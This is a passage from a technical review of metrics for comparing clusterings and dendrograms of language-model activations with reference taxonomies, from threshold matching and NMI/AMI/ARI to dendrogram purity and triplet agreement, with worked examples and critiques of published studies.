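where $n_k$ is the size of the cluster. The largest shares in the three clusters are 1.00, 0.93 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.90 therefore accepts all three clusters, and a threshold of 0.95 accepts two. The score is the share of accepted clusters, so a cluster of six words counts as much as one of six hundred.

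Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) used this rule with a threshold of 0.90 in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. They used Ward linkage to cluster BERT's last-layer activations for about 210,000 word occurrences from news text, then cut the tree into 1,000 clusters. Part-of-speech tags, such as "plural noun", matched 30% of the clusters, capitalisation matched 23%, and WordNet categories matched 3.9%.

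Annotators found a meaning in 87% of the 279 unmatched clusters they examined, so the low figure for WordNet doesn't mean that they were meaningless. Many clusters failed to match because the labels were too fine. One, for example, mixed several verb forms. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the share of matching clusters rose from 30% to 50%. Other labels were too coarse to separate sibling clusters. Two clusters of decimal numbers, one for percentages and one for sums of money, both received the tag for cardinal numbers. The part-of-speech tags also came from a classifier built on BERT itself, so its mistakes may have followed the same similarities as the clusters, which would favour a match.

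Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, automated the procedure under the name ConceptX and applied it to seven models. The share of clusters that matched some label ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for the multilingual XLM-R. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that training on several languages makes a model learn more linguistic properties. But many of the matches in the multilingual models were with strings of letters, which they attribute to the way such models split words into small pieces. Spelling therefore accounts for a good deal of XLM-R's high match rate. Clusters also had many chances to match, because the label sets ranged from suffixes to WordNet.

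The ConceptX paper almost certainly divided the overlap by the number of words in the cluster, as the earlier paper did, although its printed formula divides by the number of words that carry the label. Under the printed formula, a cluster would have to contain 90% of all nouns to match "noun". About a quarter of the clusters in one model matched a part-of-speech tag, which would be practically impossible under that formula with 1,000 clusters per layer. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) extended the function to compare a model's clusters before and after further training. It also matched clusters to task labels, calling a cluster positive if enough of its words came from sentences with a positive label.

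A count of matching clusters can look good even when most labels are missing, for example if every accepted cluster consists of nouns. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, added a second term to correct this. Their score averages alignment, the share of clusters that match a label, and coverage, the share of labels that at least one cluster matches. With $K$ clusters and $J$ labels,

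$$\lambda_\theta=\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}a_\theta(k)+\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}c_\theta(j),$$

where $c_\theta(j)$ is 1 if some cluster has $n_{kj}/n_k\ge\theta$, and 0 otherwise. They set $\theta$ to 0.95 and ignored clusters with five or fewer different words. In the example with canines and felines, alignment is 2/3, coverage is 1 and the score is 0.83.

Both terms divide by the size of the cluster, so coverage is better read as the share of labels with at least one clean cluster than as a measure of how much of each category the clustering has gathered. "Canine" counts as covered because of cluster 1, which contains half of the canines. A tag with thousands of words would count as covered if it had one clean cluster of six different words, even if all its other words lay in mixed clusters.

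Hawasly and colleagues wanted to know whether cheaper algorithms could replace agglomerative clustering, which needed about 450 GB of memory for 245,000 word occurrences. One alternative was k-means. The other, the Leaders algorithm, passes over the data once, replaces points that lie close together with their average, and then applies agglomerative clustering to the averages. Each method produced 600 clusters from a version of BERT that they had trained further to assign part-of-speech tags. At its last layer they found:

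| Method | Word occurrences | Alignment | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 0.54 |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% | 0.60 |
| Leaders | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 0.67 |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 0.72 |

On equal data, k-means covered the same share of tags but had more clean clusters. On the full data it did better still and needed under 14 GB. Leaders did slightly better on tags that describe a word's grammatical role in detail, at two of the three layers tested. These results are good evidence that k-means is better for large flat clusterings, but the measure ignores how clusters join, so it doesn't show that k-means would give a better tree.

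These scores also need careful interpretation, because the models had learned the tags in training. Hawasly and colleagues chose this set-up to have a known target in the upper layers. Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta that had no such training, reached an alignment of 27.5% and a coverage of 55.6% at layer 20. When the researchers removed words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times, which halved the data, coverage fell to 28.9%. They conclude that clustering needs data at full scale. But the drop is probably also due to the loss of very frequent words such as "the" and "of", which make up nearly all of some tags. Removing them would lower coverage at any scale. Dropping half of the occurrences at random would be a fairer test.

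Later work continued to use threshold matching. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reports that 87% of last-layer clusters in BERT, 83% in RoBERTa and 86% in XLM-R map to a part-of-speech tag. These figures are far above the 30% that Dalvi and colleagues found, probably because training on the tagging task had organized the last layer by tag. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses "coverage" in a different sense, which does not involve labels. It means the fraction of tokens that the clustering algorithm does not treat as noise, which falls from about 0.65 in early layers to about 0.4 in later ones.

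### Matching labels to nodes of a tree

Every join in a dendrogram is a candidate match for a label. A purity threshold is a poor way to choose among them, because every node below a pure node is also pure. A node of 30 canines has 58 nodes beneath it, counting single items, and each would pass as "canine". The matching rule has to score a node on how much of the category it contains as well as on how well it excludes other items.

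F1 does both. It combines precision, the share of the node's items that carry the label, with recall, the share of the label's items that the node contains. For a node of size $n_k$ and a label with $m_j$ items,

$$F_1=\frac{2n_{kj}}{n_k+m_j},\qquad \text{Jaccard}=\frac{n_{kj}}{n_k+m_j-n_{kj}}.$$

The Jaccard overlap between a node and a label is the number of items they share divided by the number of items that belong to either. Each label is matched to the node with the highest overlap. Because the overlap equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$, matching by $F_1$ always gives the same node.

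Suppose the dendrogram joins clusters 1 and 2 of the example before adding cluster 3. Cluster 1 alone has an F1 of 0.67 for canines, and the joined node, with 58 canines and 2 felines, has 0.97. Joining the clusters undoes the split that lowered the one-to-one matching score so much. If cluster 2 joins cluster 3 first, the best match among these nodes is the root, which contains every item and scores 0.75. The root gets this score on any tree in which 60% of the items are canines, even though it doesn't separate canines from the other items.

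Large nodes do so well because adding items can raise a node's score even when most of them lack the label. When a node with a score of $F_1$ merges with another group, the new node scores higher if more than $F_1/2$ of the added items carry the label. Cluster 1 scores 0.67, so its threshold is one third. The rest of the items are 43% canine, so adding a group with that proportion improves the match. Adding one canine and two felines leaves the score at 0.67, because exactly one third of the added items are canine.

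Ties are common in small trees. In the earlier example with eight nouns, the recovered tree paired dog with cat and wolf with lion. The best nodes for "canine" are the group of all four animals, which is too broad, and the single words "dog" and "wolf", which are too narrow. All three score a respectable 0.67, although the tree contains no group of canines. The same happens with "feline". The group of four also matches "animal" perfectly. To prevent such matches, a researcher can exclude the root and single items and require each label to have its own node, but should choose these rules before looking at the scores.

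A tree of 100 items can be cut into any number of clusters from 1 to 100, and picking the number that best fits the labels also uses the labels to choose the clustering. Under majority matching, this results in 100 clusters and a score of 1. The problem is harder to notice under other rules. If a tree puts the eight nouns into four pairs at random, it recovers at least one of the four categories perfectly in three cases out of seven, so a report that features the best-recovered category can present a chance result as a success. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the number of clusters in advance, or by choosing the cut with the labels of half the items and scoring it on the other half.

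People can also name the nodes. Dalvi and colleagues asked annotators whether a cluster and its sibling would form a meaningful group, such as US and UK rock bands combining into a group of rock bands. The annotators said yes for 142 of 187 clusters. This is some evidence that the joins follow meaning, but the annotators added new labels as they went along, and a broad enough label will fit many pairs. Asking the same question about clusters from distant branches would have shown how much the tree contributed.

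### Label vectors and soft annotation

A model can produce vectors for category names such as "canine" and "feline", just as it does for "dog". Golde, Jedema and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies*, use such vectors, without clustering, to test whether a given taxonomy stands out in a model's geometry. Their system, TaxMorph, has a language model rewrite a taxonomy, for example by renaming categories or moving them to other parents. They then train a small model, DistilBERT, to sort texts into the rewritten taxonomy's categories.

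Their Taxonomy Probing Metric matches names in both directions, using cosine similarity:

- From the top down, each parent goes to the set of children whose average vector is most similar to its own. The match is correct if these are its true children. TD is the share of correct matches.
- From the bottom up, each child goes to the most similar parent. The match is correct if this is the true parent and no other parent claims the child as well. BU is the share of correct matches.

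A parent claims every child that is more similar to it than its own least similar child. The metric is the harmonic mean of the two shares:

$$\text{TPM}=\frac{2\cdot\text{TD}\cdot\text{BU}}{\text{TD}+\text{BU}}.$$

The rule about claims makes the metric sensitive to outliers. Suppose "canine" has a similarity of 0.8 to "dog" but only 0.5 to "wolf", while "cat" has a similarity of 0.8 to "feline" and 0.55 to "canine". "Cat" is closest to the correct parent, but the match still fails because 0.55 is above the limit for "canine", which is its similarity to "wolf". One distant child can therefore make the matches of many other parents' children fail. The definition also requires a child's similarity to exceed the limit of its own parent. The least similar child sets that limit, so it would always fail, and so would every only child. Golde and colleagues presumably mean that the similarity must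 be at least equal to the limit.

During training, the probing metric rose along with the model's classification score, while the average similarity between parents and children fell. This supports their view that what matters is whether a parent is closer than its competitors, not how close it is. But on a collection of book descriptions, a taxonomy rewritten by Anthropic's model Haiku raised the classification score (also an F1) from 0.583 to 0.610, even though the rewritten taxonomies scored lower on the probing metric than the human ones. So a taxonomy whose names match well in a model's geometry is not always the one the model applies best.

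Wang, Haarer and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Taxonomic Networks for Unsupervised Hierarchical Prototype Discovery*, avoid choosing a node for each label. Their network learns from unlabelled images and arranges them in a binary tree of 2,047 nodes. Each image has a probability of belonging to every node, including the internal ones. Wang and colleagues rule out the Hungarian algorithm because it assumes one cluster per class, and with ten classes it would leave 2,037 nodes without a label. They annotate the finished tree instead:

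1. Run the labelled training images through the frozen network and record their node probabilities.
2. For each node $c$, add up these probabilities by class and divide by their total, which gives the class shares $P(y\mid c)$.
3. For a test image $x$, average the class shares of all nodes, weighted by the image's own node probabilities: $\hat P(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,P(y\mid c)$. The class with the highest value is the prediction.

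If every image belonged to only one cluster, this would be majority matching scored on new images. Scoring on test images keeps the score from rising automatically with the number of nodes. The same tree can serve several sets of labels. Wang and colleagues annotated one tree with the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100 and reached an accuracy of 40.7%. With the 100 narrow classes and no further training, the tree reached 26.4%. TreeVAE, an earlier method, reached 12.0% after they trained it with 100 leaves.

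On CIFAR-10, a simpler collection with ten classes, the accuracy was 68.0%, against 53.0% for TreeVAE. The TreeVAE figure comes from that method's own paper, so the two accuracies may have been computed with different matching methods. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the internal nodes, because their accuracy is well above their leaf purity of 54.3%. But soft membership can produce such a gap without any internal nodes. Suppose there are two leaves and two equally common classes, and every image belongs 60% to the leaf of its own class and 40% to the other. Leaf purity is 0.60, but the weighted average is 0.52 for the right class and 0.48 for the wrong one for every image, so accuracy is 1. Repeating the evaluation with only the leaves would show how much the internal nodes add.

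Soft annotation also cannot support a claim about nesting on its own, because it measures how well the nodes together predict a class but not where the class sits in the tree. A class spread over leaves in distant branches can be as easy to predict as one that fills a single branch.

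## Scoring agreement at one level of the taxonomy

A cut through a dendrogram puts every item in a cluster, and one level of the reference taxonomy gives every item a label. The scores in this section all use a table of counts, in which $n_{kj}$ items belong to cluster $k$ and carry label $j$. As before, $n_k$ is the size of cluster $k$, $m_j$ is the number of items with label $j$, and $N$ is the total number of items. The scores differ in which mistakes affect them and in the value a random clustering would get.

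### Purity, homogeneity and completeness

Purity is $\frac1N\sum_k\max_j n_{kj}$, the score given by majority matching. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, take the formula from earlier work by Zhao and Karypis and note that it does not measure whether items of the same class are in the same cluster.

Purity also ignores everything in a cluster except its most common label. Other scores based on matching share this weakness. Rosenberg and Hirschberg illustrate it with 15 items from three classes of five, grouped into three clusters. Each cluster has three items from one class. In one version the other two items come from two different classes, and in the other they come from the same class. The second version is better because each cluster mixes two classes instead of three, but purity is 0.6 for both.

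Their own measures use entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. Write $L$ for the labels and $C$ for the clusters. The uncertainty about an item's label, before and after learning its cluster, is

$$H(L)=-\sum_j\frac{m_j}{N}\log_2\frac{m_j}{N},\qquad H(L\mid C)=-\sum_{k,j}\frac{n_{kj}}{N}\log_2\frac{n_{kj}}{n_k}.$$

Four equally common labels have an entropy of 2 bits. Exchanging the roles of labels and clusters gives $H(C)$ and $H(C\mid L)$. Homogeneity and completeness are then

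$$h=1-\frac{H(L\mid C)}{H(L)},\qquad c=1-\frac{H(C\mid L)}{H(C)}.$$

Homogeneity is 1 when every cluster contains a single label, and completeness is 1 when every label stays within a single cluster. Each is easy to maximise alone. Putting every item in its own cluster gives perfect homogeneity, and putting all items in one cluster gives perfect completeness. V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two,

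$$V=\frac{2hc}{h+c},$$

and there is also a weighted version for researchers who care more about one of them. In the example with 15 items, V-measure is 0.14 for the first version and 0.39 for the second.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about the label that comes from knowing the cluster:

$$I=H(L)-H(L\mid C)=\sum_{k,j}\frac{n_{kj}}{N}\log_2\frac{N\,n_{kj}}{n_k\,m_j}.$$

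Its maximum depends on the data, so researchers usually divide it by some average of the two entropies. With the arithmetic mean, normalised mutual information is

$$\mathrm{NMI}=\frac{I}{\tfrac12\,[H(L)+H(C)]}.$$

Homogeneity equals $I/H(L)$ and completeness equals $I/H(C)$, so their harmonic mean, the V-measure, equals this NMI. A paper that lists both V-measure and arithmetic NMI therefore lists the same score twice. For their version of NMI, Strehl and Ghosh (2002) divided by the geometric mean of the two entropies, and some researchers use the larger or smaller entropy. According to its documentation, *normalized_mutual_info_score* in the Python library scikit-learn uses the arithmetic mean by default and does not correct for chance.

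A random clustering scores higher on V-measure when it has more clusters. Rosenberg and Hirschberg describe the measure as completely independent of the number of clusters, but this is right only in the sense that the formula works for any number. In *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009) compared a fixed "true" clustering with 10,000 random clusterings for each of many cluster counts. Average NMI rose steadily with the number of clusters, most noticeably when there were few items per cluster, so a random clustering with seven groups would tend to score higher than a random one with three.

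Their remedy, adjusted mutual information, subtracts the value expected by chance:

$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{I-\mathbb E[I]}{\tfrac12\,[H(L)+H(C)]-\mathbb E[I]}.$$

The expectation is an average over all random clusterings that keep the sizes of the clusters and labels as they are. Under this model the number of items that cluster $k$ shares with label $j$ follows a hypergeometric distribution, which gives

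$$\mathbb E[I]=\sum_{k,j}\sum_{n\ge 1}\frac{n}{N}\log_2\frac{N\,n}{n_k\,m_j}\cdot\frac{\binom{m_j}{n}\binom{N-m_j}{n_k-n}}{\binom{N}{n_k}}.$$

AMI is 1 for identical groupings and 0 when the mutual information equals its expected value. Vinh and colleagues put the geometric mean in the denominator of their main version and list the arithmetic mean as an alternative.

Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, explain the bias by considering how much information is needed to send the labels to someone who already knows the clusters. The sender must first transmit the table of counts, then specify which items in each cluster carry which label. Ordinary mutual information leaves out the information needed to send the table. If every item has its own cluster, the table alone reveals every label, so nothing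 remains to be sent and the clustering appears to contain all the information about the labels, even though it contains none.

They tested the consequences on artificial networks with known communities. One of the algorithms was Leiden, the graph method described earlier, with a resolution of either 1 or 10. Over a wide range of networks, the higher resolution produced far too many communities, yet received a higher NMI score than the lower one. NMI, unlike AMI, even indicated structure in networks whose communities were too weak for any algorithm to detect.

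Jerdee and colleagues still prefer a different correction, which subtracts the information needed to specify the contingency table. They object that AMI's random clusterings spread each label almost evenly over the clusters, while real clusterings usually resemble the labels to some degree. They also want to divide by $H(L)$ alone, because the entropy of the clusters in the usual denominator can reverse the ranking of two clusterings. Dividing uncorrected mutual information by $H(L)$ gives homogeneity, which did worse than NMI in their tests, so this normalization makes sense only with their correction. In practice AMI and the new measure gave fairly similar results, so the objection to AMI, though sound in theory, doesn't seem a strong reason to avoid it.

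### Counting pairs

The Rand index, which dates from 1971, is the share of item pairs that clusters and labels treat alike, whether together or apart. Most pairs belong apart when there are many categories, so even a poor clustering agrees with the labels on most pairs. Hubert and Arabie corrected this in 1985. Let $S=\sum_{k,j}\binom{n_{kj}}{2}$ be the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a label, $A=\sum_k\binom{n_k}{2}$ the number that share a cluster, $B=\sum_j\binom{m_j}{2}$ the number that share a label, and $T=\binom N2$ the number of all pairs. The adjusted Rand index is

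$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-AB/T}{\tfrac12(A+B)-AB/T}.$$

Here $AB/T$ is the expected value of $S$ under the same model of random clusterings that AMI uses. ARI can be slightly negative when a clustering does worse than chance.

Large categories dominate ARI because the number of pairs within a category grows roughly with the square of its size. A category with 100 items has 4,950 pairs, while ten categories with 10 items each have 450 in total. A clustering can therefore scatter the items of all ten small categories with little effect on its ARI.

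Rosenberg and Hirschberg also cite Meilă's concern that pair-counting scores may not be on a linear scale after correction for chance, because the chance level varies widely between data sets. An ARI of 0.4 in one study may therefore not represent the same quality of clustering as 0.4 in another.

### Scores for the eight nouns

The tree recovered for the eight nouns differs from the reference only in pairing dog with cat and wolf with lion. Cutting it into two, four and eight clusters gives these scores, with arithmetic means for NMI and AMI:

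| Clusters | Labels | Purity | Homogeneity | Completeness | NMI (= V) | AMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | animal, plant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | canine, feline, tree, flower | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 4 | canine, feline, tree, flower | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 8 | canine, feline, tree, flower | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The two-cluster cut matches the labels at its own level perfectly. Against the finer labels, its completeness is still 1 because it keeps every category together, but its homogeneity is only 0.50. Researchers will see this pattern if they score a cut against labels that are too fine.

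For the four-cluster cut, the labels have an entropy of 2 bits. The two plant clusters leave no uncertainty about the label and the two animal clusters leave 1 bit each, so the average is 0.5 bits and homogeneity is $1-0.5/2=0.75$. NMI is also 0.75, but chance alone would produce most of that score. If the eight nouns are split into four pairs at random, each noun has a one in seven chance of being paired with the other noun in its category, so the split recovers $4/7$ of a category on average. With $r$ recovered categories, NMI is $(4+r)/8$, so its expected value is about 0.57.

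Because every cluster and every label has two items, AMI and ARI are both equal to $(r-4/7)/(4-4/7)$ here, which is 0.42 when $r$ is 2. A score of 0.42 could be due to chance, because 13 of the 105 possible pairings score at least as high. A permutation test would take that into account.

The eight singletons show why purity and NMI are unsafe when the number of clusters can vary. A clustering that puts each noun on its own is useless, but its purity is 1 and its NMI is higher than that of the four pairs. NMI also depends heavily on the normalisation, since dividing the mutual information by the larger entropy would give 0.67, by the geometric mean 0.82 and by the smaller entropy 1. AMI and ARI are both 0, because every random assignment of the eight nouns to eight single-noun clusters gives the same score.

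The two corrected scores rank the two-cluster and four-cluster cuts differently against the four categories. AMI is higher for the two-cluster cut, and ARI is higher for the four-cluster cut. The two-cluster cut is too coarse and the four-cluster cut contains a real mistake, and it isn't obvious which of these flaws a single score should penalise more.

### Twenty languages in Gemma 2

For their benchmark of 20 languages, with 500 prompts each and SAE features from layer 0 of Gemma 2, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report most of these scores, and they include random assignment as a baseline:

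| Method | ARI | NMI (= V) | Homogeneity | Completeness | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour graph with Leiden | 0.315 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.525 | 0.005 |
| Agglomerative (Ward) | 0.130 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.078 |
| K-means | 0.118 | 0.278 | 0.264 | 0.293 | 0.112 |
| Random assignment | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.042 |

The neighbour graph is clearly best on every score that uses the labels. Chance agreement is not a serious concern, because random assignment has an NMI of only 0.007. But an ARI of 0.315 is still far from recovering the languages. If the clusters were about as large as the languages, this ARI would mean that roughly 35% of pairs within a cluster share a language, compared with 5% of random pairs.

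Homogeneity divided by completeness equals $H(C)/H(L)$. Since $H(L)$ is $\log_2 20$ for 20 equally common languages, the two scores also give the entropy of the clusters. For the neighbour graph, it equals the entropy of about 23 clusters of equal size, compared with about 15 for k-means and about 13 for agglomerative clustering. This helps answer a question left open earlier, whether Marin-Llobet and Ferrando merged clusters when they aligned them with languages. Merging would have left at most 20 groups, whose entropy could not exceed that of 20 equal clusters, so the scores for the neighbour graph must describe the original clusters.

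Sorting the prompts by script alone gives a baseline for these scores. Eight of the languages have a writing system that none of the others shares in full: Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Thai. The other twelve use the Latin alphabet. The result would be eight pure clusters and one cluster of 6,000 prompts. This baseline would have an ARI of 0.16, higher than agglomerative clustering and k-means but not the neighbour graph, and an NMI of 0.67, higher than all three.

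The two scores disagree because the large Latin cluster contains about 18 million pairs, mostly between different languages, and these dominate ARI. NMI gives more credit for isolating the other eight languages. Two of the methods score lower than sorting by script on both measures. The neighbour graph probably finds some distinctions among languages that share a script, since its ARI is twice that of sorting by script, but it also splits or mixes languages that script alone would separate.

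The method with the best ARI has the lowest silhouette of the three, probably because the silhouette favours compact clusters like those k-means produces. It compares an item's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Clustering on a neighbour graph can recover a long, irregular region that holds one language, and such a cluster gets a poor silhouette even when its membership is right.

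### The number of clusters in the ablation

The second run, the ablation of the graph method's settings on 17 languages, is harder to interpret. As the number of clusters grew from 185 to 396, NMI tended to rise, from about 0.15 to 0.175, while ARI fell from 0.031 to 0.016.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando blame the low ARI on the smaller data set, which does make a neighbour graph less reliable, because each prompt has fewer close neighbours in its own language. Simple calculations can estimate how much the number of clusters contributed. The table below covers the settings with the fewest clusters, the paper's default settings, and one of the two settings with the most. For comparison, it also gives the ARI that the clustering would have if every cluster contained a single language, and the NMI that random clusters would get, both assuming clusters of equal size.

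| Clusters | Reported ARI | ARI of pure clusters | Reported NMI | NMI of random clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | 0.031 | 0.15 | 0.155 | 0.13 |
| 271 (default) | 0.024 | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.17 |
| 396 | 0.016 | 0.07 | 0.175 | 0.22 |

At the default settings, splitting languages could by itself lower ARI to about 0.10, which would explain much of the gap between the ablation and the main benchmark. The rest of the drop, to 0.024, must come from mixing languages, and fewer prompts may well explain that.

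The number of clusters needs an explanation. In the main benchmark, which presumably used the same default settings, the clusters had the same entropy as about 23 clusters of equal size. A graph method doesn't normally produce many more clusters from a third of the data, so the two runs may have differed in some other way.

The NMI columns are more worrying because, at the default settings, random clusters of equal size would score as well as the reported clustering. The real clusters can't have been equal in size, because with 396 clusters the reported NMI is below the reference value. Unequal sizes would probably lower the chance values, so some of the reported NMI likely reflects agreement beyond chance. The positive ARI also suggests this, and AMI would have shown how much of the agreement was due to chance.

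Marin-Llobet and Ferrando suggest that NMI rises at higher resolution because distinctions within languages emerge, but splitting a cluster that holds one language lowers NMI, because it increases the entropy of the clusters and leaves the mutual information unchanged. NMI can rise only if the finer clusters separate languages better or if smaller clusters fit the labels better by chance. Chance is the more likely explanation because ARI falls, and Jerdee and colleagues found the same bias when they raised the resolution of Leiden. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also take the narrow range of NMI as a sign that the method is robust to its settings, but a score close to its chance level would vary little too, and ARI nearly doubles over the same settings.

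The silhouette is also misleading here. It is between 0.29 and 0.43 in the ablation, far above the 0.005 in the main benchmark, even though the clusters match the languages much less well.

Neither run tests whether the clusters recover language families. The labels are flat, so mixing Spanish with Portuguese lowers the score as much as mixing Spanish with Thai. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers searched for SAE features that respond to Romance or Slavic languages, but they started from the family labels. To test the hierarchy, they could cut the Ward dendrogram into a few large clusters and score those against the families. At layer 0, they would also have to show that the clusters matched the families better than a grouping by alphabet would.

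### Which scores to report

A study should report both ARI and AMI at each level of the taxonomy. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2016), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, recommend ARI when the reference categories are large and equal in size, and AMI when they are unequal and some are small. ARI therefore suits an invented taxonomy with balanced categories, while AMI often suits a natural one, since a sample of animals may have fifty mammals and three amphibians. But category sizes usually change from one level to the next, and a study that switched scores between levels could not compare the levels. Where the two scores disagree, the table of counts will usually show why.

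Studies should also report homogeneity and completeness as separate numbers, since they show whether a poor match comes from clusters that are too coarse or too fine. Neither is corrected for chance, so readers also need the number of clusters and some indication of their sizes. Purity and NMI are mainly useful for comparison with older papers. A study that includes NMI should name the normalisation, and studies should not use purity or NMI to rank clusterings with different numbers of clusters.

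## Scoring the whole tree

ARI, NMI and the other flat scores measure one clustering at a time, so two clusterings can both score well without fitting into the same tree. Suppose a researcher runs k-means on the eight nouns twice. With four clusters, it reproduces canines, felines, trees and flowers exactly. With two, it separates animals from plants, except that it puts oak with the animals. Purity is 1 with four clusters and 0.88 with two, but oak and pine share a cluster in the first result and are in different clusters in the second, so no tree contains both results. The same can happen when broad categories come from one layer of a network and narrow ones from another.

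Cuts through a single dendrogram always nest, so if the cuts at two levels both match the taxonomy perfectly, the levels nest correctly. Scores are rarely perfect, though. If 90% of items are right at each of two levels, anywhere from 80% to 90% could be right at both.

A cut can also fail when the tree is correct. Suppose the canines form a cluster at height 1, as do the felines and the trees. The canines and felines then merge at height 2, and rose joins tulip at 2.5. The tree contains all four categories, but no single cut returns them all, because the canines and felines merge before the flowers form a cluster.

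Tree scores compare the arrangement of the whole dendrogram with the taxonomy. To see how they differ, it helps to have a second wrong tree beside the one that pairs dog with cat and wolf with lion. The "crossed" tree below gets all four categories right but joins canines to trees and felines to flowers:

```
Reference:  (((dog, wolf), (cat, lion)), ((oak, pine), (rose, tulip)))
Recovered:  (((dog, cat), (wolf, lion)), ((oak, pine), (rose, tulip)))
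Crossed:    (((dog, wolf), (oak, pine)), ((cat, lion), (rose, tulip)))
```

### Dendrogram purity

Dendrogram purity extends purity from flat clusters to trees. For every pair of items with the same label, find their lowest common ancestor (LCA) in the dendrogram and calculate the share of items below it that carry this label. The score is the average over all such pairs. With $P$ as the set of pairs and $\mathrm{pur}$ as that share,

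$$\mathrm{DP}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P}\mathrm{pur}\big(\mathrm{LCA}(a,b)\big).$$

Each of the four categories contains one pair. In the recovered tree, dog and wolf first join at the node for all animals, where half of the items are canines, so this pair scores 0.5. Cat and lion also score 0.5, and the two plant pairs score 1. The average is 0.75.

The crossed tree scores 1 because each category has its own node, and dendrogram purity does not depend on how those nodes are joined higher in the tree. With the labels "animal" and "plant", the crossed tree drops to 0.67 and the recovered tree rises to 1, so a study needs to compute the score at every level.

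Palumbo and colleagues use dendrogram purity to judge hierarchies of image clusters. On CIFAR-10, their method starts from a flat clustering with an accuracy of 0.995 and reaches a dendrogram purity of 0.988. This score mostly measures the flat clustering, because nearly every pair of images with the same label is already together in one leaf. Joining the ten leaves in any other order would give about the same score.

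Their second score, Least Hierarchical Distance, averages the smallest log-distance in the tree between items that have the same label but fall into different clusters. Lower is better, but the score unfairly favours very shallow trees. On CIFAR-100, an earlier method called DeepECT produced only two or three leaves and reached 7% accuracy, yet it had the best distance, 0.121, which Palumbo and colleagues mark as an artefact.

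### Shared groups

The Robinson-Foulds distance comes from the study of evolutionary trees. It counts the groups that appear in one tree but not the other. A group here is the set of items below an internal node, leaving out the root. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of groups in the two trees, the normalised distance is

$$\mathrm{RF}=\frac{|G\setminus G'|+|G'\setminus G|}{|G|+|G'|}.$$

The reference tree has six groups: animals, plants and the four categories. The recovered tree also has six and shares four of them, so each tree has two groups that the other lacks, and the distance is $(2+2)/12=0.33$. The version for unrooted trees counts the division between animals and plants once instead of twice, which gives 0.40. Papers should therefore name the version they use.

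The crossed tree also shares four of the six groups and gets the same distance. A researcher who thinks that mixing animals with plants is a worse mistake than pairing dog with cat won't see the difference in this score.

The distance can also rise sharply when a single item is misplaced. If dog moves next to rose and everything else stays put, only the groups felines and trees remain intact, and the distance doubles to 0.67. In a deep tree, one misplaced item can break every group on the path between its old and new positions.

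### Triplets and join heights

Triplet agreement applies the definition of nesting directly. For any three items in a binary tree, one pair joins before the third. If $t(a,b,c)$ is the pair that joins first in the reference and $t'(a,b,c)$ the pair that joins first in the dendrogram, the score is

$$\mathrm{TA}=\binom{N}{3}^{-1}\sum_{a<b<c}\mathbf 1\big[t(a,b,c)=t'(a,b,c)\big].$$

Eight items form 56 triplets. The recovered tree agrees with the reference on 52 of them, a score of 0.93. The four that disagree are the only triplets made up entirely of animals.

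The tree gets every triplet made up only of animals wrong, yet it still scores 0.93. This is because 48 of the 56 triplets combine two animals with a plant or two plants with an animal, and the top split alone determines these. A tree that gets this split right but arranges everything below it at random will on average get a third of the other eight triplets right, for a score of 0.90. The problem is a little milder with larger trees, but a top split into two equal halves still determines about three quarters of all triplets.

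A simple remedy is to group the triplets by the reference node at which they separate and report the agreement for each node. In this example, agreement is 48 of 48 at the root, 0 of 4 at the animal node and 4 of 4 at the plant node. The unweighted average across nodes is 0.67, and all the errors are at the animal node.

Cophenetic correlation also takes the heights of the joins into account. The cophenetic distance between two items is the height at which they first share a branch. For $u_{ab}$ in the reference and $u'_{ab}$ in the dendrogram, with means $\bar u$ and $\bar u'$,

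$$r=\frac{\sum_{a<b}(u_{ab}-\bar u)(u'_{ab}-\bar u')}{\sqrt{\sum_{a<b}(u_{ab}-\bar u)^2\,\sum_{a<b}(u'_{ab}-\bar u')^2}}.$$

With heights of 1, 2 and 3 for the three levels of joins in both trees, the cophenetic correlation is 0.87. Statisticians more often use this term for the correlation between a dendrogram's heights and the distances used to build it. That version measures how well the tree summarises the distances and doesn't involve a taxonomy.

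A reference taxonomy usually has no heights, so the researcher has to invent them. If the root were at height 10 instead of 3 in both trees, the correlation would be above 0.99, because the gap between animals and plants would account for almost all of the variation. A rank correlation is 0.95 in both cases. It doesn't depend on the invented heights, but it still gives most of the weight to the top split.

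| Score | Recovered tree | Crossed tree |
|---|---|---|
| Dendrogram purity, four categories | 0.75 | 1 |
| Dendrogram purity, animal and plant | 1 | 0.67 |
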